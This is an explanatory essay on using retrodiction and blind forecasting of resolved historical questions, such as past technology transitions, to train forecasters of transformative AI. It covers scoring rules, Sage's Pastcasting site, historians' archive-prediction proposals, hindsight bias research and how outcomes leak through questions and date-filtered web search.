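# Retrodiction of past technology transitions as training for forecasting transformative AI

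## What retrodiction is and why forecasters of AI would practise it

Retrodiction is predicting something about the past without knowing the answer, then checking the prediction against what happened. A forecaster might read the trade journals and electricity statistics of 1900, look at nothing printed later, and estimate the probability that most factories would run on electric motors by 1920. The outcome is already on record, so the forecaster can score the estimate immediately. This appeals to people who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, because they get very little feedback on their own questions.

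A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. Someone who gives an even chance of full automation by 2040 may wait until then for a single result. Informed people also disagree widely about when such changes will come, and revise their forecasts by large amounts. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, but by November Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, appeared on Patel's podcast with a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning the year by which Erdil thought the chance was even (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's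 forecast had changed too, since the first part of Patel's April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

Neither of them had a long-range forecast resolve in between. Patel's main reasons were the speed of AI progress in mathematics and what it implied for AI research. Those may be good reasons to change a forecast, but nobody has scored Patel, or anyone else, on how well they turn such news into dates for transformative AI.

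### How far apart the forecasts are

The earliest forecasts in the range are for the next year or two. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that, without any slowdown, there was a 1 in 3 chance of having, within a year, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" likely to arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

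A standing panel of experts gave much later dates in spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The panel answered before the mathematical results of the autumn, so its members may have changed their forecasts since. Lambert (2026), writing after those results in *I expect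 rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expected models to become superhuman at engineering computing clusters without becoming dramatically different in nature.

Some of this spread comes from people forecasting different events under similar names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also found that survey answers change substantially with the framing of the question. It reports that the medians are unstable too. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and a survey a year later put the date at 2047.

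But wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked every expert the same questions, and roughly half the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two researchers on the same team, one of them Erdil, differ by factors of two or three on key milestones.

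### The feedback that does arrive

Some long-range questions resolve early. Murphy and colleagues' panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The review gives the lower and upper quartiles of the experts' answers as 30% and 81%. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026, so the panel's answers can already be scored, fourteen years before the deadline. Todd (2026) reviewed eighteen months of such results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly all forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted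 pace, later revised to about 75%.

Practising only on AI questions that resolve soon has several drawbacks. A question about whether something will happen by a distant deadline can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline, so for years the only long-range questions anyone can score are those on which forecasters who expected fast progress were right. Results from a single year are also correlated. Someone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2026 will have missed a dozen questions for the same reason, which is closer to one lesson than twelve. *Introducing Pastcasting*, which presents a website for practising on resolved questions, adds that short-horizon questions may differ systematically from long-horizon ones, and that forecasting platforms often heavily reward whoever reacts first to news. That speed is of little use for a forecast about 2040.

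Past technology transitions give forecasters completed cases with long horizons. A technology transition is the process by which a new technology spreads and changes production or daily life, and the invention is only one part of it. The Erdil and Besiroglu interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes the Industrial Revolution as a set of complementary changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived, with added horsepower as one of them. A forecaster working through a past transition has to judge how long the complementary changes would take, and forecasting transformative AI requires the same judgement.

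Forecasters disagree about whether AI belongs with those cases. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that AI's impact within a decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to rank AI in 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, they gave a 35% probability to level 8 and 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. Choosing the reference class, the past cases to compare AI with, is therefore itself a forecast.

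### Three activities under one name

**Forecasting resolved questions blind**, or pastcasting, is the activity in the factory example. The forecaster gets a vantage date and sources from before it, states a probability, and then sees the outcome. This is the only one of the three activities that can train a person, because the forecaster makes many judgements and gets a score after each. The scores also measure the forecaster's skill. Both uses require that the forecaster not know the outcome, which is hard to arrange for something as famous as the electric motor.

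Historians tend to use "retrodiction" to mean predicting undocumented parts of the past. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) urge historians to write down what they expect closed archives to show before the archives open. In one of their examples, a historian had concluded that the issue of Britain's First World War debt to the United States was effectively laid to rest in 1940, but archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that it caused diplomatic friction for decades. The historian's conclusion was an implicit prediction about unseen papers, and it was wrong. Gill and colleagues propose that scholars state such predictions openly, with a level of confidence, either in an article or in a report they register before visiting the archive. Scholars could also check the implicit predictions in older books.

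Because no one has seen the evidence, knowing the answer can't influence anyone's prediction. But historians must wait for the archive to open before they can check their predictions, and some papers no longer exist. The exercise mostly tests a historian's interpretation and trains the historian slowly if at all. Gill and colleagues also propose a retrodiction tournament, which is close to pastcasting. The organisers hold newly released documents, and the participants predict what is in them. A series of tournaments could train people, though the stated purpose is to find out which scholars and methods do well.

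**Backtesting** applies a forecasting method to past data and scores the result on later data. A researcher might take the rule that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year, fit it to prices up to 1990, and check its prediction for 2000 against the actual price. The forecaster can also be a program. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, which combines thousands of questions from forecasting tournaments with news articles ordered by date, so that a program sees only what human forecasters could have read at the time. Backtesting tests a method rather than training a forecaster, although the researcher does learn how far to trust the rule. If the researcher keeps adjusting the rule until it fits the later data, that data can no longer serve as a test.

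### The Bayesian argument

One argument for retrodiction, separate from its use as training, is that anyone who claims to learn from history is already doing it, usually without noticing, and might as well do it carefully.

The argument rests on Bayes' theorem. Let M be a model of how the world works, which may be a set of equations or just a hunch, and let E be what happened. Then

P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E)

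The left side, P(M | E), is how much to believe the model after seeing the event. P(M) is the belief held beforehand. P(E | M), the likelihood, is the probability of the event under the model, and it is the only term through which the event can favour one model over another. To find it, a forecaster has to work out what the model implied using only the facts available before the event. For example, some economists thought central planning was unworkable. The collapse of the Soviet Union supports their view only if that view made a collapse more probable, in advance, than rival views did. If the collapse was equally probable under both views, it favours neither, however well either explains it afterwards.

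In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster compares two models of technology transitions. Under the "slow" model, a major technology has a 20% chance of reaching half its eventual users within twenty years of first sale. Under the "fast" model, the chance is 60%. The forecaster initially gives each model a 50% probability, then looks at three past technologies.

| Technology | Half its users within 20 years? | Probability of that result, slow model | Probability of that result, fast model | Belief in the slow model afterwards |
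|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Second | No | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Third | Yes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 57% |

After the first case, the probability of the slow model is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or two thirds. The third case reverses most of the change from the first two. Suppose the forecaster already knew that the first technology had spread slowly and, with that in mind, put the fast model's probability of a "no" at 0.7 instead of 0.4. The probability of the slow model would then rise only to 53%, and the forecaster would learn almost nothing from the case. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one had seen an outcome coming, distorts the likelihoods in this way.

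Forecasters of AI sometimes record a probability before the outcome is known, so no one has to reconstruct it later. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluation organisation, published estimates which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own forecasting model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of at least that size by then. If a rival model had given it 20%, this result would have shifted the odds between the two models at least fivefold in the rival's favour.

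For most of history, someone has to reconstruct the probability that a model would have implied for what happened, and this is where the argument is weakest. A loose, unwritten model rarely implies a definite probability, so someone who favours the model can choose one that makes it look good. The forecaster must also set aside facts from after the vantage date, but may reasonably keep today's understanding of economics or physics, since the aim is to judge the models people would use now. The outcomes in question partly shaped that understanding, so keeping it lets in some knowledge of them. The Bayesian argument shows that learning from history requires these likelihoods, but not that people can estimate them well.

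### Scores and calibration

Forecasters should practise with a proper scoring rule, under which they expect to score best by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The two commonly used rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the answer to the Millennium Prize question is "yes", an expert who said 81% scores (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036 and one who said 30% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The rule is proper because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q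 − p), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest at q = p.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero at best and otherwise negative. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium problem that year. If AI does solve one, a 5% forecast scores ln 0.05, or −3.0, a 1% forecast scores −4.6, and a 0% forecast scores minus infinity. The Brier score gives the first two similar penalties, 0.90 and 0.98, and never goes above 1. Forecasters of transformative AI should care about the difference between "unlikely" and "practically impossible", so they have reason to track the logarithmic score.

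Scoring two models on past cases with the logarithmic rule is also the same calculation as updating between them with Bayes' rule. Over the three technologies in the table, the slow model's logarithmic scores add up to −2.06 and the fast model's to −2.34. The gap of 0.29 is the logarithm of 4/3, which matches the table's final odds of 4 to 3, or 57% to 43%, in favour of the slow model.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 30% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A second forecaster answers 10% to sixty of the questions, six of which resolve "yes", and 60% to the other forty, twenty-four of which do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores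 0.15, because the forecasts also separate more likely events from less likely ones.

Measuring calibration requires many questions. With 20 independent forecasts at 70%, chance alone moves the share that come true by about ten percentage points either way, enough to hide the difference between a well-calibrated forecaster and a plainly overconfident one. With 100 forecasts, the variation is under five points. Forecasters can't observe a hundred transitions to transformative AI, so anyone who wants that many results on long-horizon questions within a working life has to get most of them from the past.

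## How practice on resolved history is run

The best-developed practice scheme is a website called Pastcasting, which uses resolved questions from forecasting platforms, the largest ready source of them. Sage, which Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin founded in 2022, launched the site that year. Other people have proposed blind history lessons, blind archive research and tournaments for historians. Most of those proposals seem not to have been carried out, and none of them deals specifically with technology transitions.

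### Sage's Pastcasting website

The questions come from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two public forecasting platforms. The site sets each question's vantage date to a day when the question was still open.

Users do their research with a built-in search engine that works in two stages. It first uses an ordinary search service to find pages dated no later than the vantage date. But publishers sometimes edit pages after posting them, so a page dated March may contain news from June. The site therefore looks up each result in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. This second stage is much slower, and according to *Introducing Pastcasting*, some users skip it and read the first results, which may include later edits.

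A search filter can't remove what users already remember, so the site has a button to skip a question. Its builders also planned to show widely known questions less often over time. When a commenter asked what would stop people from pretending not to know an answer, Sage replied that it had no general solution. It relies on users' honesty and intends the site for training and for games among people who trust each other.

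The site scores each forecast against the crowd, meaning the platform's combined forecast at the vantage date. If *p* is the probability the user gave to what actually happened and *c* is the probability the crowd gave to it, then

score = ln *p* − ln *c* = ln(*p* / *c*)

Suppose the crowd's forecast was 0.4 and the user says 0.2. If the event happens, the score is ln(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69. If it doesn't happen, the user gave 0.8 to the actual outcome and the crowd gave 0.6, so the score is ln(0.8/0.6), or about +0.29. Copying the crowd always scores zero. The rule is still proper because the user's answer doesn't affect the crowd's term, so subtracting that term can't change which answer is best.

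Even so, a short session is weak evidence of skill. If the true probability is 0.2 on every question, a user who enters 0.2 while the crowd enters 0.4 gains an average of only 0.09 per question. If the questions are also independent, that user still has about a one in five chance of trailing the crowd after 20 questions, and about a 1% chance after 100. Remembering an answer has a much larger effect, since someone who knows that the event happened and enters 0.99 against the crowd's 0.4 gains 0.91, about as much as the first user expects to gain from ten questions.

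Sage argues that the site exercises more of a forecaster's skills than ordinary calibration training does. In calibration games, players answer trivia questions and state how confident they are, which trains them to turn a feeling of confidence into a number. Before entering a number, a pastcaster also has to choose a reference class, extrapolate a trend, weigh opposing views and decide which news source to trust, none of which calibration games train.

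The few comments under the announcement give some idea of what users thought. One person who had used the site a little found it awkward, had trouble searching for the kind of information they normally forecast from, and couldn't tell whether it helped more than forecasting on other platforms. They would also remember that something had happened but not that it happened after the question's deadline, so their first guess was wrong in a way that no one forecasting at the time would have been. Questions about technology history would often cause this error, since most people know that factories switched to electric motors but not when.

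Another commenter thought the site looked like the way to get better quickly at medium- or long-term forecasting, but had hardly used it and asked for a review from someone who had used it more. A third enjoyed it but found that 2 of the 30 questions they looked at revealed the outcome in their descriptions.

The post *Calibration Practice* explains how to do a rougher version of the exercise without Sage's software. The forecaster who wrote it found calibration games too remote from real predictions, so they picked a Metaculus category with many questions, filtered for the resolved ones, and used a browser extension to hide the columns that show the answers. They found fewer usable questions than they had hoped, but enough for a good exercise. Even when they knew the general outcome, the details were often uncertain enough to be worth a guess. The post now directs readers to Sage's site.

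The do-it-yourself version sets no past date to forecast from, so the forecaster answers with everything they know today. This makes it closer to a quiz on half-remembered news than to forecasting. It also doesn't compare the forecaster with the crowd. A commenter on the post points out that anyone can show near-perfect calibration by predicting only easy things, such as rolls of dice. Comparison with the crowd removes most of the reward for choosing easy questions, because the crowd does well on them too.

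### History with the ending withheld

Two proposals would use history instead of recent news for the exercise. *Blinded Historians* (2021), a short blog post, suggests giving a historian archives and newspapers only up to a certain date. The historian writes an analysis of the forces at work, predicts what comes next, and only then learns what happened. They may use any method. If a method did well on several such cases, people would have a rough idea of how far to trust it when applied to the present.

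The other proposal, *Predictive history classes* (dkl9, 2023), is for schools. dkl9 complains that pupils learn to explain events they have already been told about, and argues that someone who can explain any outcome equally well knows nothing. Teachers would instead cover past events and the patterns behind them, then ask pupils to predict parts of events they had never studied. Exams would use real but obscure events, which have correct answers that pupils are unlikely to know.

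Readers raised enough objections that dkl9 collected them in a follow-up, *problems with predictive history classes*, and conceded that some might make the idea unworkable. One objection was that nobody knows how to predict history well, so there is nothing to teach. dkl9 answers that pupils can be marked against professionals, so if experts get 30% right, a pupil who gets 25% has done well. But dkl9 admits that if experts are barely better than guessers, lucky pupils will score as well as skilled ones.

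Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts, including a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria, and asked what the parties would decide. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts picked the right decision 32% of the time and undergraduates 29%, compared with 28% for guessing. An exam would need about 500 questions for a four-point advantage over guessing to equal two standard errors.

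The same researchers got much better results with a different method in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007). They asked experts to list similar past conflicts and rate how similar they were, and an administrator derived the forecast from those lists. Accuracy rose to 46%, and to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. At 46%, the exam would need only about 25 questions. So there may be something to teach, although the study covered only eight conflicts, and the experts in the 60% group may have been better forecasters to begin with.

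Another objection is that chance decides more of history than people suppose. One reader wrote that nobody who had followed Napoleon's career up to 1815 could have been confident he would lose at Waterloo. This is a good reason to ask pupils for probabilities, since a pupil who said 50% would lose little whichever side won. Chance is also probably less of a problem for technology transitions than for battles. The share of factories with electric motors depends on thousands of separate decisions, and no single decision can reverse the trend.

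A harder problem is that the question itself hints at the answer. If a class has reached 1939 and the teacher asks whether there will be a war in Europe, the pupils can guess why. To hide the answer, the teacher would also have to ask about years when war looked likely but never came, and the reader who raised this problem doubted that anyone would want to spend as much time on those years. Metaculus questions have less of this problem because people wrote them before the outcome was known, whereas anyone writing a question about 1900 today already knows what happened.

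Summaries of a historical situation have a similar defect, since historians wrote them with the ending in mind. dkl9 would use only news reports from the time. These are often badly biased, but people forecasting the present have to work with biased news as well.

The remaining objections concern schooling more than forecasting. One reader, a historian, argued that schools teach history to give everyone a shared cultural grounding, and that the discipline already has its own evidence-based method to teach. Others feared that a teacher could pick cases that all supported the same political lesson. dkl9 suggests requiring cases from many places and periods, but has no answer for who would enforce this. A later commenter thought prediction would make indoctrination harder, because pupils would mostly learn how inaccurate their predictions are.

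### Predicting what the archives hold

The four designs that Gill and colleagues propose for testing historians' judgement differ mainly in who checks the predictions and when.

The easiest way to record predictions is to put a paragraph of them near the end of an ordinary article, or in an online appendix, with the reasoning for each. The political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did something like this in 2000, when they set out what Soviet archives should show if their account of the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War was right. Someone has to go back and check the predictions before they can test anything.

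A scholar who registers predictions before the main archive visit or interviews can check them within the same project, and can't quietly change them to fit the findings.

The third design checks the predictions in older books, and Gill and colleagues suggest using the work of Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian whose critics say Marxism clouded his judgement. The opening of the Soviet archives in the 1990s made it possible to check much of what he and others wrote about the Soviet Union. Hobsbawm expected that an enormous amount of the earlier literature would have to be thrown away, but Gill and colleagues would prefer to score it first. Scoring is difficult because old predictions are often vague enough to defend afterwards, and the books rarely say how confident the historian was.

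The fourth design, the retrodiction tournament, is the one that could produce many scores. Participants get some background on newly released documents and predict their contents, either by choosing from a short list of options or in their own words. The organisers record each prediction along with the participant's confidence, assumptions, methods and reasons, then compare the prediction with the document. They could hold the tournament online or at a conference, publish a leaderboard, and admit non-experts.

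A retrodiction tournament would be modelled on the forecasting tournaments of the 1980s and 1990s, in which experts made nearly 30,000 forecasts of world events. Philip Tetlock, who reported the results and is one of Gill's co-authors, found that experts who explained everything through one big idea ("hedgehogs") did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas ("foxes") showed modest foresight. A retrodiction tournament could test whether the same is true of judgements about the past. It takes more organising than the other designs and depends on recruiting participants, but many people would answer the same questions, so the organisers could compare methods as well as individuals.

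All this is still a proposal, and the article reports no results from a retrodiction tournament. In a related pilot project, Gill and colleagues plan to collect and test up to 300 retrodictions on human rights, nuclear proliferation and sovereign debt, partly through tournaments, but no results appear to be public. One forecasting tournament did produce some retrodictions, apparently as a side effect. According to the University of Waterloo's *The Tournament*, participants predicted values for the year after the latest published figure, and for the economy and public health that year was already over.

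Gill and colleagues answer three objections:

- **History is unpredictable, and its lessons don't carry from one case to another.** They reply that nobody knows whether this is so, and that testing predictions is the way to find out. Some people do forecast the future reliably better than others, so some may be better at predicting the past.
- **Historians already revise their work when new evidence appears.** Some do. Veronica Wedgwood rewrote her 1935 biography of the Earl of Strafford and published the new version in 1961. But Gill and colleagues consider such revisions rare and often implicit, and say that scholars seldom examine why the earlier judgement was wrong.
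- **Scholars will make mistakes in public.** The reply is that they already do so whenever they fill a gap in the record, and that historians correct each other all the time.

The first reply justifies running a tournament but gives no reason to expect it to go well. Gill and colleagues are themselves cautious about how accurate it would be. They cite a study in which social scientists predicted how depression, prejudice and political polarisation would change in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and did no better than a sample of ordinary Americans.

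### Horizons, subjects and missing trials

| Scheme | Subject | Time from vantage date to outcome | Wait for the answer | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastcasting website | Mostly recent events | Mostly under a year or so | None | Yes |
| Metaculus with answers hidden | Mostly recent events | No vantage date | None | Yes, informally |
| Blinded historian | Any documented period | Organiser's choice, up to decades | None | No known case |
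| Predictive history class | Obscure past events | Teacher's choice, up to decades | Until marking | No known case |
| Pre-registered archive prediction | Contents of unseen records | Does not apply | Until the archive visit | Rarely |
| Retrodiction tournament | Contents of newly released records | Does not apply | Until the organisers score it | No published results |

The schemes in use have short horizons because the questions on forecasting platforms do. *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analyses 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a hobbyists' site that opened in 2008. About 76% had less than a year to run, and only 3% had more than five years. Metaculus had few resolved questions that ran for more than five years. These figures are several years old and the stock of long questions has grown since, but Metaculus opened only in 2015, so none of its questions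 can have run for longer than eleven years, whereas electrification took several decades.

Someone who practised only on questions lasting a few months might also learn to correct too little for overestimating how likely events are on longer questions. On both platforms, forecasters overestimated how often the events they were asked about would happen, and the bias seemed to grow with the time left before a question resolved. Comparing raw scores would not reveal the problem. PredictionBook's users had better Brier scores on questions with more than five years to run (0.140) than on those with less than one (0.162), plausibly because the long questions were easier.

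No practice scheme built on the history of technology seems to exist. The closest is a game on Sage's website, which Adam Binks announced as ten estimation questions "all about big picture history". Estimating quantities is useful practice, but players don't forecast from a chosen date in the past.

Pastcasting could not simply be extended back to 1900, because there was no forecasting platform then and so there is no crowd forecast to score against. An organiser would have to compare users with each other or with a simple base rate. The reading material would be easier to control in one respect, since nobody can edit a newspaper printed in 1900. Archive tournaments could also cover technology. An organiser with unpublished company records could ask participants what year each plant stopped using its steam engine, and very few people would know the answers.

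There also seems to be no controlled trial comparing how well forecasters predict new events with and without pastcasting, or practice on resolved questions. The closest substitute is a study of feedback on general knowledge. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) had 1,481 people judge which of two cities was larger and found that immediate feedback did not improve their calibration.

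## How knowledge of the outcome leaks in, and how to measure it

Hindsight leakage happens when knowledge of the outcome affects a forecast that is meant to be blind. Most obviously, the forecaster can remember the outcome, but the question and the sources can also reveal it, possibly without the forecaster noticing.

### Memory and judgement

The classic experiments on this problem are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel descriptions of about 150 words of episodes they were unlikely to know. One was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. About 12,000 Gurkhas, fighting in mountains that suited them, faced British commanders used to fighting on plains. The students gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without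 one.

One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four read something false. All the students judged how likely each outcome had been in light of the passage. Those who read only the description gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than people who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

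In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. The difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the ending, and the difference was 8.7 points. Anyone who knows how electrification turned out and tries to forecast it as if from 1900 is in much the same position as the students who knew the ending.

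Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. So a forecaster who knows the outcome may pick out different evidence from a newspaper than one who doesn't, and still sincerely report having relied only on that newspaper.

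Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. For one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, is described so similarly that it may use the same data.

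One or two failures don't change the overall finding much, because the wider literature is large. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't know it. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an effect of similar size, a correlation of 0.17, which it called small. Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities.

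Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't seem to be enough to avoid it. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warnings have no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) are more hopeful about having people explain how things could have turned out differently. In a study they describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Guilbault and colleagues may have missed this effect because they pooled the technique with others that don't work. Roese and Vohs recommend considering only two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives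 were implausible.

A forecaster working as if from 1900 could write down two ways factories might have kept steam power for another forty years. This takes a few minutes and probably reduces hindsight bias a little. Being a historian of technology may not help at all, since the evidence on whether expertise reduces the bias is mixed. Roese and Vohs also report that the bias is stronger when a better story leads to the outcome, so having read a good history of electrification may make it worse.

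Language models have a similar problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what was known before January 2023, then asked them about later events, some from before the end of the models' training data and some from after it. Without the instruction, the models did far better on the events that their training data covered. The instruction closed 48% of that gap.

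Li and colleagues also checked that events outside a model's training data weren't simply harder to forecast. On the same questions from the last three months of 2024, a model whose training data covered most of the period had a Brier score of 0.136, while one whose data ended in September scored 0.204. The two models scored similarly on questions whose answers neither could have seen.

When the models had the instruction and had to reason step by step, over 98% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. Their forecasts still benefited from what they had learned about later events. An organiser therefore can't conclude that a human forecast was made without knowledge of the outcome just because the forecaster's notes contain only facts from before the vantage date.

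### How a question can give away its answer

In 2021 a forecaster could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 could include the question, with "no" as the answer. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so "no" was the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025. Anyone who knew when the test took place could therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

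The example comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which also reports how common such questions are. In one research team's set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved before their deadlines, like a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A forecaster could infer the answers to these questions from their inclusion in the set. In another team's set, the share of such questions was at least 10%.

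Questions can also leak the outcome when people write them after the event. Paleka and colleagues examined a set that another team had generated from news articles, and estimated that over 90% were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One was whether a body would be found inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. The 90% is a subjective estimate, but Paleka and colleagues also trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind, without giving it any news. It got up to 80% right on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which people had written before the event, it got 55%, where guessing would get 50%.

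A simple solution to the Queen Elizabeth problem is to use only questions where every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Questions about old technologies easily meet this condition. If the deadline was 1920, the answer has been available for a century, whichever way it went.

The question-writing problem is harder to avoid in exercises about history. In an invented example, 30 of 100 developments that someone in 1900 might have asked about happened within twenty years. A question writer working from history books includes all 30, but only a third of the 70 that didn't happen, because the books seldom mention the rest. About 56% of the questions therefore resolve "yes". A forecaster who always gives the true base rate of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.315, while one who has noticed the writer's habits and always says 56% gets a better score of 0.246.

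In that case the exercise does harm, because its feedback rewards forecasters for expecting change more often than it occurs. They might then do the same on questions about AI, which nobody has selected by outcome.

### Sources from after the vantage date

A search engine's date filter does not reliably hide later information from someone forecasting from a past date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the filters on Google and DuckDuckGo with about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the filter to the day each question opened, fetched about 100 pages per question, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the date, and 41% had a page that directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the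 figures were 81% and 55%.

Publishers had updated some of the pages. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages had new links next to old text, such as a 2016 article beside a headline about a missile launch in December 2023. One page had a last-updated date of 2020 but included the fact that Finland joined NATO in 2023.

Omissions can also reveal the outcome. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran from 1951 to 2025 listed no war, which more or less settles whether there was one by 2024. Similarly, if a thorough history of a period leaves out an invention, a reader can guess what became of it.

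El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of these leaks by asking a language model to forecast 93 questions for which the search had found the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.11 when it saw pages with major leaks and 0.24 when it saw only clean pages. The latter was no better than its score with no pages, and barely better than forecasting 50% every time. These were the worst-affected questions, so the effect on a whole backtest would be smaller.

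The filters did worse for older dates. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. A filtered web search would be nearly useless for a vantage date of 1900, because almost all web pages about 1900 date from long afterwards. Sage's Pastcasting site reduces the problem for recent questions by showing archived copies of pages, but web archives only go back to the 1990s.

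Search results can reveal the outcome even when every page is old, if the search engine's ranking reflects later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who saw them would have reason to wonder why a virology laboratory mattered. Libraries and archives may create a similar bias, since people are more likely to keep, scan and reprint documents about technologies that later became important.

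Figures can also be revised later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, after which many databases no longer included the original numbers. Similarly, nobody in 1900 had an economic historian's later estimate of that year's factory productivity.

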